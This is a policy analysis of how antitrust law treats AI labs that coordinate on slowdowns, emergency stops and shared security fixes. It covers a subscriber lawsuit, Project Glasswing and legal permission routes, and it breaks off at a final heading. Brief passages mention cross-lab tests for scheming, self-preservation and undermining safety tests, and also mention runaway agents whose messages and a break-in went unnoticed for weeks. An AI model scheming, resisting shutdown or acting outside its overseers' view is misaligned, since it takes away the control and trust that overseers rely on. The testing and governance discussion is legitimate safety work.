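Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies behind these products agreed to improve them more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of a subscription. They want a jury trial, three times their damages and an injunction to stop the alleged conduct.

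The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that Amodei's essay was an offer and the other leaders' replies were acceptance. They cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings because, they say, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that they do not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. They have little need to, since the Supreme Court refused in 1978 to let the engineers plead safety as a reason for competing less.

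The public statements probably do not amount to an agreement. "Dario is right" leaves open what SpaceXAI would do, if anything. Altman's one specific promise that day was about evaluators, who could work inside OpenAI without slowing it down. The companies could argue that each reacted separately to the same essay, as filling stations react to the same jump in oil prices. But Amodei's proposal looks a little like the public offers to rivals that the FTC warns about.

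Lehane's statement is more awkward for the defendants, because a shared reaction to an essay can't explain work that began before it. How much it hurts them depends on what the three labs were working on. Common safety tests would probably fall under the rule of reason, but a conversation about when to release the next models could be very damaging. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages to find out what the work was. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the case against SpaceXAI seems to depend largely on Musk's three words.

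The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence. They say Amodei asked for one because he understood that the plan was risky under antitrust law, and that OpenAI then went ahead without it. The claim about Amodei is weak, since a careful company may ask permission for something that turns out to be legal. The claim about OpenAI is stronger but depends on an ambiguous sentence. Altman had welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He could have meant the evaluators, a joint slowdown or both.

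If asking openly for permission becomes evidence of guilt, lawyers may advise labs not to ask in future. Labs may then avoid useful cooperation or cooperate quietly. The plaintiffs themselves say they don't object to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

Subscribers who sued would also have trouble measuring their loss. A court would need to compare the models they got with better ones they might have got sooner, and to separate the effects of any joint slowdown from delays a company chose alone. OpenAI, for example, had already paused some training over the summer for its own reasons.

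The four companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment on 19 September, the day after the filing. No court had tested the allegations by then.

### The argument over a waiver

The labs want permission to slow down together mainly because slowing down alone would put a lab at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This makes sense as a safety argument, because a lab is more likely to slow down if it loses nothing by doing so. But the same words would alarm an antitrust lawyer, because they describe rivals protecting each other from competition.

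The employees' claim that no company can slow down alone is a bit too strong, because OpenAI did so in the summer. But OpenAI delayed its work by only weeks, and Amodei was asking for a year or two, which could ruin a lab that would survive a shorter delay.

It is also unclear how much permission the companies wanted. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for talks would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them. American permission would also not protect the labs in Europe, where, as Constantin points out, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

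"Moat" is business slang for anything that protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the labs of using safety to defend their market. President Trump had already rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

The accusation of self-interest has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Still, an exemption alone would give the labs weak protection from competitors, because any developer that stayed out of the agreement could keep training and catch up. The labs would be much better protected if they also wrote the standards that newcomers had to meet.

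David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, opposed new rules more generally. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks later praised the labs for "accepting responsibility" when they signed voluntary commitments. On this view, a lab that thinks it should slow down is free to do so, and the government doesn't need to license labs or set their pace. This doesn't address the employees' worry that competition punishes a careful lab.

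Critics of big technology companies attacked the waiver on different grounds. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver "a ruse" and argue that companies can structure safety talks without one. The lawyer Evan Miller makes a similar but much milder argument in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, where he says existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over the waiver suggests. These arguments seem right about most conversations and shared tests, but they are less convincing about Amodei's second step, because a limit on how fast rivals may advance is much closer to an output restriction than a conversation is.

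In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

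One expert gave an answer more troubling for the labs, objecting even to the idea that existing law could approve a slowdown "to the extent safety requires". Officials would then have to weigh lost competition against a benefit of another kind, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. At least one respondent accepted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope otherwise. These invited opinions bind no court, but they suggest that a lab can expect little support from antitrust specialists for a general licence to slow down.

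### A lawsuit to stop development

Other plaintiffs think the labs have slowed down far too little. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the lab leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

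Subscribers are suing four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, while nonprofits are suing the same four, plus Meta, to make them stop. A lab could satisfy both groups, at enormous cost, by deciding on its own to stop training, because Section 1 forbids certain agreements but does not require anybody to build a better model. A court order against all five companies would also slow them together without any agreement among them.

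The plaintiffs in both lawsuits quote the leaders' public statements. The subscribers claim that Amodei's essay was an offer to collude, and the nonprofits claim that warnings like his are an admission of danger. Labs that already hesitate to tell rivals about their failures now have another reason to say less, which would be bad for emergency coordination even if both lawsuits fail.

### What the labs have done since

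The main joint step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, a second internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

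The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It commits signatories to inspection and meetings but doesn't limit how fast anyone trains. The president's signature is useful evidence of good intentions, but it can't suspend the Sherman Act, just as Roosevelt's assurance couldn't suspend it for US Steel. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

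Separately, Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might ease the pressure on OpenAI to release models quickly, although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with its outside evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now put more weight on legislation and proposed five elements for it:

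- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to test and audit them;
- outside evaluators would work inside the labs;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- a further rule would pace the most capable models.

A law would avoid the antitrust problem, but Amodei said that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

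Anthropic also adopted a small limit on its own pace. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, who wants the labs to stop altogether, finds this almost laughably small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

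Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that there are six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. That is far less than the year or two that Amodei had said in September would make a large difference, but he calls the wait a first small step and an experiment. Two weeks of caution with a new model could also catch some problems early, since OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face break-in. It would be too short for others, since OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' messages almost eight weeks before the company understood what was happening.

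None of these measures is a joint pause. The labs share some commitments about inspection, and at least three have worked together in private, but each promise that affects speed comes from a single company.

### A slowdown and an emergency stop

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as controlling when companies in one country or worldwide develop AI above a specified level of capability. An emergency stop is for labs that discover a dangerous training method and need to stop using it until they understand the problem, which doesn't require a theory of how fast AI should advance over the next two years.

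A slowdown is harder to define and maintain than a three-day stop. Somebody has to measure capability before a model exists, decide what rate is safe and keep checking for years. Developers outside the agreement also have far longer to catch up. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, which may be partly true, but a three-day stop doesn't depend on it. A slowdown is also legally riskier, because it is long and broad by design.

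Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. But he was arguing against a general halt, and Anthropic had stopped all its own cybersecurity tests in a single day that July. It would be consistent for a lab to reject a long pause but agree to a short one after a serious incident.

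The plans for a slowdown could nevertheless make an emergency stop easier. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators who already know a lab's systems could tell its rivals within hours whether it had really stopped. Chicago's permanent examiner similarly knew the condition of the trust companies before the panic of 1907. Evaluators could also check a stop without giving competitors access to the lab's research. The Pujo committee worried about competitors gaining similar access when bankers inspected each other.

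The accord's regular meetings are less suitable for emergencies, because companies use them to set standards and a lab with a dangerous model can't wait for the next one. In his November essay, Amodei also welcomed White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline is closer to what rival labs need in an emergency, but this one would connect governments.

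## Can labs pool fixes without shutting out or slowing down others?

Rival labs have cooperated more on fixes than on pauses. In 2026 Anthropic gave several competitors access to a powerful hacking model so they could fix their own software, and most of the large American labs later backed a shared repair team. Antitrust law is fairly permissive about this kind of cooperation, but companies can abuse the arrangement by agreeing to hold back improvements or by keeping a fix from smaller competitors.

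### What labs can share

A pooled fix can take several forms, and they differ in how much work they leave for the company that receives them.

| What a lab shares | Example | What the recipient still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A software patch | JFrog's repairs after the July break-in | Install it and check that nothing else breaks |
| A detection tool | A filter that recognises a jailbreak | Test it on its own customers' requests and adjust it |
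| Use of a stronger model | Project Glasswing | Find and repair its own flaws |
| Joint safety testing | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests in 2025 | Work out the cause and design a repair |

Companies can easily share a patch because every copy of a program contains the same code. If one line fails to check the length of an incoming message, a patch that replaces that line works wherever the program runs.

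A language model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, and each lab has trained its own. When lab B trains its model to refuse a jailbreak, a great many weights shift slightly. Lab A can't copy those shifts, because its model has a different size and design and the same weight does a different job in it, if it exists at all. (Two companies that both use the same open-weight model could copy them.)

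Lab B could send its training examples instead, perhaps 2,000 versions of the jailbreak with the right response to each. Lab A would then have to train on them and check that its model still answers legitimate questions and blocks slightly reworded versions of the jailbreak. The examples might also reveal something about lab B's methods. A filter is easier to share, since it reads the text going into and out of a model and doesn't depend on the model's weights.

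### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public, and offered it only to eleven launch partners and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the partners. Google is a direct rival, and Microsoft and Amazon also develop models. OpenAI and Meta were not listed.

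The partners could use the model but did not get its weights. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free usage, after which they would pay. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and asked the partners to share with each other what they learned, as far as they could.

Anthropic sacrificed less by doing this than it would have by giving away a safeguard. It kept its technology, gained publicity and future customers, and learned how the model performed on real software. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already had business ties with Anthropic because they sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

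By 22 May, about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the May instalment of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

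Repairs came much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the usual 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it.

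That excuse was weaker by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities and 629 patches, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, though, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. There was also a backlog. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the outside check. Some of the backlog may be duplicates, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November after the company found many of them. The rest are real weaknesses in other people's software, and Anthropic has to keep the list secure until somebody can deal with them.

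### How much did the stronger model help?

Outside reviewers agree that Mythos Preview was a real advance but disagree about which part of the work it improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, meaning building an attack that works. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

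The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But the partners had also started spending far more on the search, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The most telling case is curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

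Epoch AI suggests that the practical benefit lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered most. Later data make the claim about judgement look doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity's employer sells competing information about software flaws, but anyone could check the ledger.

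In an emergency, then, lending rivals a stronger model solves only part of the problem. A large company can pay more engineers to repair its code faster, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Its *Daybreak* (2026), which describes the company's programme for defenders, emphasises producing patches rather than finding more flaws.

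### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated differently in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

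OpenAI tested whether Claude put its developer's rules ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against its instructions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists other problems the companies looked for, including flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests.

According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both labs found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. The Claude models were good at following the right instructions. They also often declined to answer when unsure, so they invented fewer facts but answered fewer questions.

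The results don't give a reliable ranking, because each lab designed its own tests and chose what to look for. The exercise was more valuable as a check on blind spots, since a lab that builds both a model and its tests can make the same mistake in both. It didn't produce a shared fix. If Anthropic showed that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help criminals, OpenAI still had to retrain or restrict the model on its own.

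The labs tested only models that the public could already use. Felstead suggested that they feared regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics later repeated this in comments to the US antitrust agencies, but it cited Felstead's article, so its comments are not independent evidence. There is firmer evidence of commercial distrust. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools in the month the results came out, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

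This limit would be serious in an emergency. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so no rival could have tested it under the 2025 arrangement.

### Preparing a repair in secret

Rivals can prepare a fix and release it together, as they did in 2008 to repair the internet's naming system. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a web address, such as a bank's, into the number computers use to find the site. Early that year, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a way to make DNS servers accept false answers, which would let an attacker send the bank's customers to a copy of its website.

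A server checked that an answer carried the same identifying number as its question, one of only 65,536 possibilities. Attackers had long known they could guess the number, but after a wrong guess they usually had to wait until the server asked about that name again. Kaminsky saw that they could ask about one made-up name after another at the same bank, getting a new guess each time, and that a correct guess let them slip in a false address for the whole site. The repair made servers also vary the port, a second number attached to each question, so an attacker had to guess both, out of about four billion combinations.

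Kaminsky first told Paul Vixie, whose organisation produced the most widely used DNS software. On 31 March, sixteen people from the affected software makers and other experts met at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed to prepare their patches privately and release them together on 8 July. The patches didn't reveal what Kaminsky had found, because varying the port was already a known general precaution. He planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate before then, so that companies would have about a month to install the patches.

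The details stayed secret for more than three months before the release but only thirteen days after it. Some experts publicly doubted that the flaw was new, so Kaminsky briefed a few of them. On 21 July another researcher guessed most of how the flaw worked, and a security firm that knew the details published them by mistake. Attack code was public within two days, and by the end of the month somebody had used the flaw against an AT&T server in Texas. Apple had not patched its server software when the details leaked. Microsoft's patch cut off some users of a popular firewall from the internet, and the first patch for Vixie's software slowed down busy servers.

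The plan still largely succeeded, since most major suppliers had patches ready before the attackers had a method. A few people kept the secret while they worked, but keeping it became much harder once thousands of outsiders knew there was something to find.

AI has probably made such secrets harder to keep. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, launched Akrites, a joint repair effort whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. A shared team handles reports confidentially, works with a program's maintainers and puts the repair into the original program. If nobody maintains the program any more, the team will do it. Jonathan Corbet, who edits a news site about Linux, objected that a flaw is hardly secret if anyone's AI model can find it, and that confidentiality might just slow down the repair.

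A case from that autumn gives Corbet's objection some support. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work with maintainers and security companies on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. One security firm found a critical flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, found it independently, so an attacker might have found it too. But the two months also gave companies such as Cloudflare time to prepare protections before the flaws became public. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged that the effort ran into trouble at the end, rather as the 2008 effort had.

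### When rivals agree not to improve

In 2008, competing companies agreed not to release a security patch before a common date. Customers were better off because the delay was short and protected them, and no company agreed to make a worse patch. Similar cooperation among carmakers has gone wrong.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been working together on pollution controls since the 1950s and shared their patents without charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would install a new device before the others. For example, it alleged that they could have installed devices to capture engine fumes on cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that they told California exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967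 models, even though they could have had them ready for the 1966 models.

The companies settled that October without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents to others for free.

The European case is firmer, because the companies admitted their part. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 on cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a fluid called AdBlue to break down harmful gases. The companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they assured each other that none would, and they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, because it had revealed the cartel.

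The Commission objected to only part of the carmakers' cooperation. It told them that a standard opening for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software raised no competition concerns. Labs could apply much the same distinction. They could probably build a common monitor for runaway agents, but they should not agree to cap monitoring at 20% of each lab's computing power.

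The simplest safeguard is to agree only on a minimum and leave every lab free to do better. In an emergency, however, one lab's early repair can alert attackers to the same flaw at other labs. Labs that want to release a repair together could set a date and let any lab release early if attacks have already begun. An early release would expose the labs that weren't ready, but their customers would already be in danger from the attacks.

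Each lab should also tell regulators separately what is technically possible. Officials might then hear conflicting accounts and take longer to decide, but that is better than hearing a single account from companies that would all like more time, as California allegedly did.

Free sharing can slow improvement even without an agreement to delay. If a lab has to give every new safeguard to its rivals, it gains little by inventing one first. Labs could limit the pool to emergency repairs or pay each other for what they use, though negotiating the price could delay urgent repairs. ICLE's comments on patent pools suggest another limit. ICLE defends pools of technologies that companies need to use together, but two filters that do the same job are substitutes, so pooling them might remove the competition to build a better one.

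### When a rival can't get the repair

Suppose labs A, B and C develop the only filter that stops a dangerous jailbreak, and refuse to share it with lab D, a smaller competitor with the same weakness. Lab D has to either withdraw its model or sell one it knows is unsafe, and its customers will probably move to the other three.

The US Supreme Court has dealt with comparable exclusions in other industries. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), it ruled against a newspaper-owned news agency whose rules let members obstruct applications from their local competitors. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a shop as automatically illegal, but suggested that the answer could differ if a group had market power or sole control of something its rivals needed to compete. Labs A, B and C would come close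 to fitting that description.

A single company has far more freedom than a group of competitors to choose whom it deals with. This matters for Project Glasswing, which Madhavi Singh calls a risk under Section 1 in a ProMarket article. She argues that a court could see the project as a collective refusal to deal, since Google could secure its browser with Mythos Preview while smaller competitors went without. But Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself, and there is no sign that Google had a say in the other choices. The browser example is also weak, because Mozilla used the same model to fix Firefox. Singh's argument is stronger for small cybersecurity firms, which had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks while those companies had the better tool.

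Some developers suspect that labs will use safety as an excuse to keep the best models for their own products. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* quotes the investor Martin Casado, who expects that the most powerful models will soon be available only to the companies that make them. Casado has a stake in the question because he sits on the board of a company that both buys from and competes with Anthropic. Still, outsiders can't easily tell a real security restriction from a commercial one if the lab doesn't publish its reasons.

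Written conditions for access would help if they concerned security and not whether the applicant is a competitor. ICLE likewise wants favourable treatment for joint work on safety standards if the work stays open and non-discriminatory. However, vetting applicants takes time, and every extra company is another place from which a secret can leak.

Labs can reduce the harm to outsiders by sharing the repair more widely than the details of the attack. They could tell only a few companies how the jailbreak works, then give the finished filter to everyone on the same day. Akrites does something like this when it puts repairs into the original program, where companies that never paid or contributed can use them. Outsiders still lose some time, because insiders can prepare while the flaw is secret.

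It would also be better if competitors did not choose who hears first. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's plan for flaws in open-source software leaves that decision to the software's maintainers. The labs' own models have no neutral maintainer, so the labs would need an outside body to decide, and would have to trust it to keep the flaw secret. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over work like Glasswing.

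Labs would have a weaker excuse for denying a competitor a patch than the New York Clearing House had for refusing to help Knickerbocker Trust. Cash lent to one bank was not available to another, but any number of companies can install the same patch. In an emergency, labs might reasonably ration time on a powerful model, which is limited, but not patches.

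## What legal permission could be ready before an emergency?

Before an emergency, rival labs could have clear legal permission to share warnings and repairs, and supervised permission to pause together briefly. Neither is fully in place. The law that best protects warnings expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The procedure that might best protect a joint pause took five months to set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, so labs and officials would have to complete it before an emergency.

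To be useful, legal permission has to protect labs from private lawsuits as well as government ones. An informal assurance like Roosevelt's would not stop customers from suing, as four subscribers did in September.

### The routes compared

| Route | What it covers | Who approves it, and how fast | Whom it binds | Private antitrust suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Whatever the agencies describe | FTC and Justice Department; months to write, then immediate | Nobody, though the agencies usually follow it | Still possible |
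| Business review letter | One proposed plan | Justice Department; usually months, about a week in the pandemic | Nobody | Still possible |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, but not a pause | No approval; companies file a notice | Courts | Still possible, but damages are limited |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Cyber warnings and defences | No approval; immediate | Courts | Blocked for covered sharing |
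| Defense Production Act agreement | Actions in the approved agreement, perhaps including a pause | A senior official and the Attorney General; months | Companies that sign | Companies get a defence |
| New exemption | Whatever Congress chooses | Congress; possibly years, then immediate | Courts | Congress could block them |
| Legal duty to stop | A halt that the law requires | Congress, and perhaps a regulator | Every lab the law covers | Obeying is not a violation |

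### Guidance and letters

The FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new collaboration guidance between 23 February and 24 April 2026. They do not seem to have issued any since. The experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November were still asking for it. The agencies may be sympathetic, since Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC in March, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

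Restoring the old text would help the labs very little. It contained "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, which would exclude the leading labs. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes, but a joint pause works best when no such effort is still running.

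*Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) proposes broader safe harbours for AI. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, thinks the greatest danger is that unclear rules will deter useful cooperation. He wants the agencies to say they will ordinarily not challenge joint research, safety testing or technical standards. He would also allow rivals to coordinate on safeguards and on signs that somebody is misusing a model. But his safe harbours exclude "naked agreements" on output, so even this permissive proposal would leave most joint pauses unprotected.

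A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, and the department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. The first answer does not give the companies immunity, because the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can still sue.

The process can be quick when officials want it to be. In a joint statement in March 2020, the two agencies promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. In early April, the Justice Department cleared a plan by five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to help the government supply protective equipment.

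When Felstead wrote in 2025, no lab seemed to have asked for such a letter about safety work. He suggests that labs may fear the third answer, which would leave them more exposed than before they asked. That fear is reasonable, but a week is too long to wait once a dangerous flaw is known, so labs could sensibly ask now about a standard plan, such as a 72-hour withdrawal of one flawed feature.

### Two statutes that already help

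The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) protects companies that research, test or produce something together. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and widened it in 1993 and 2004. The Act has no expiry date. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, rather than triple that amount, and the companies may recover their legal fees if they win.

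This suits a shared project to build a monitor for runaway agents. It suits a hurried phone call less well, because the guarantee of rule-of-reason review applies to companies "making or performing a contract", so the labs would need to sign a research contract beforehand.

The act doesn't cover a joint pause. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, such as a joint withdrawal of a model. It also excludes most limits on members' other research, which would include a halt to training.

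The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection. Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or by helping each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. The act therefore covers some joint work on fixes as well as the sharing of warnings. No official has to approve the exchange.

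If lab A's model has a flaw that lets strangers steal customers' passwords, lab B could probably send its filter to lab A under this law. The law would be much harder to apply to a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, because it is about threats to information systems. It would not cover an agreement to switch off a feature, which is neither information nor technical help. The act also explicitly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive plans.

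The more immediate problem is that the law keeps expiring. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). A stopgap spending law in September extended it to 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

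Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal of the law to include a provision on free speech. His complaint is about the federal cybersecurity agency's past conduct, not AI or antitrust. A lab that discovered a flaw while the law had lapsed might still send a warning, but its lawyers would have to rely on the agencies' 2014 policy statement, which does not prevent anyone from suing.

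### A supervised agreement in the pandemic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 lets the president bring competitors together to make "voluntary agreements and plans of action". A company that follows an approved agreement gains a defence against antitrust claims.

Most of the act is temporary. A Senate draft of the September stopgap law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December. But Section 708 is among the few provisions that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

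The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the pandemic to let medical suppliers work together. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020, and FEMA's agreement on making and distributing critical healthcare resources took effect on 17 August. It was meant to get more protective equipment, medicines and other supplies to the places that needed them, which could require rivals to reveal what they had in stock and where they were sending it.

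Section 708 required approval for both the agreement and each plan of action under it. FEMA had to consult the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC before it approached the companies, and then develop the agreement's text at meetings with public notice. FEMA's administrator had to certify that the agreement was necessary. The Attorney General had to find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved through an agreement less harmful to competition, or without any agreement. The companies then needed a plan of action for each specific kind of work, such as supplying protective equipment, and each plan had to pass the same tests.

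Officials from FEMA, the Justice Department and the FTC were entitled to notice of the companies' meetings and could attend them. The companies had to keep minutes, transcripts and other records, which officials could inspect and copy. The public could ask to see these records too, with exceptions for confidential material.

The protection had limits. A company using the defence had to prove that it had followed both the agreement and the rules. It lost the defence if the plaintiff showed that the company had acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Attorney General could change or end the agreement at any time, and the companies would have no protection for what they did afterwards. Agreements under section 708 last five years unless officials renew them with fresh findings.

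It is hard to tell how much the agreement improved supplies, because the government was also buying equipment, placing priority orders and paying for new factories. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes FEMA's use of the DPA as sometimes novel, and reports that some members of Congress doubted FEMA was equipped for the job and that FEMA said it may have had too few trained staff. The agreement is therefore better evidence that officials can supervise cooperation among rivals than that they do it well.

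### What would fit an AI incident

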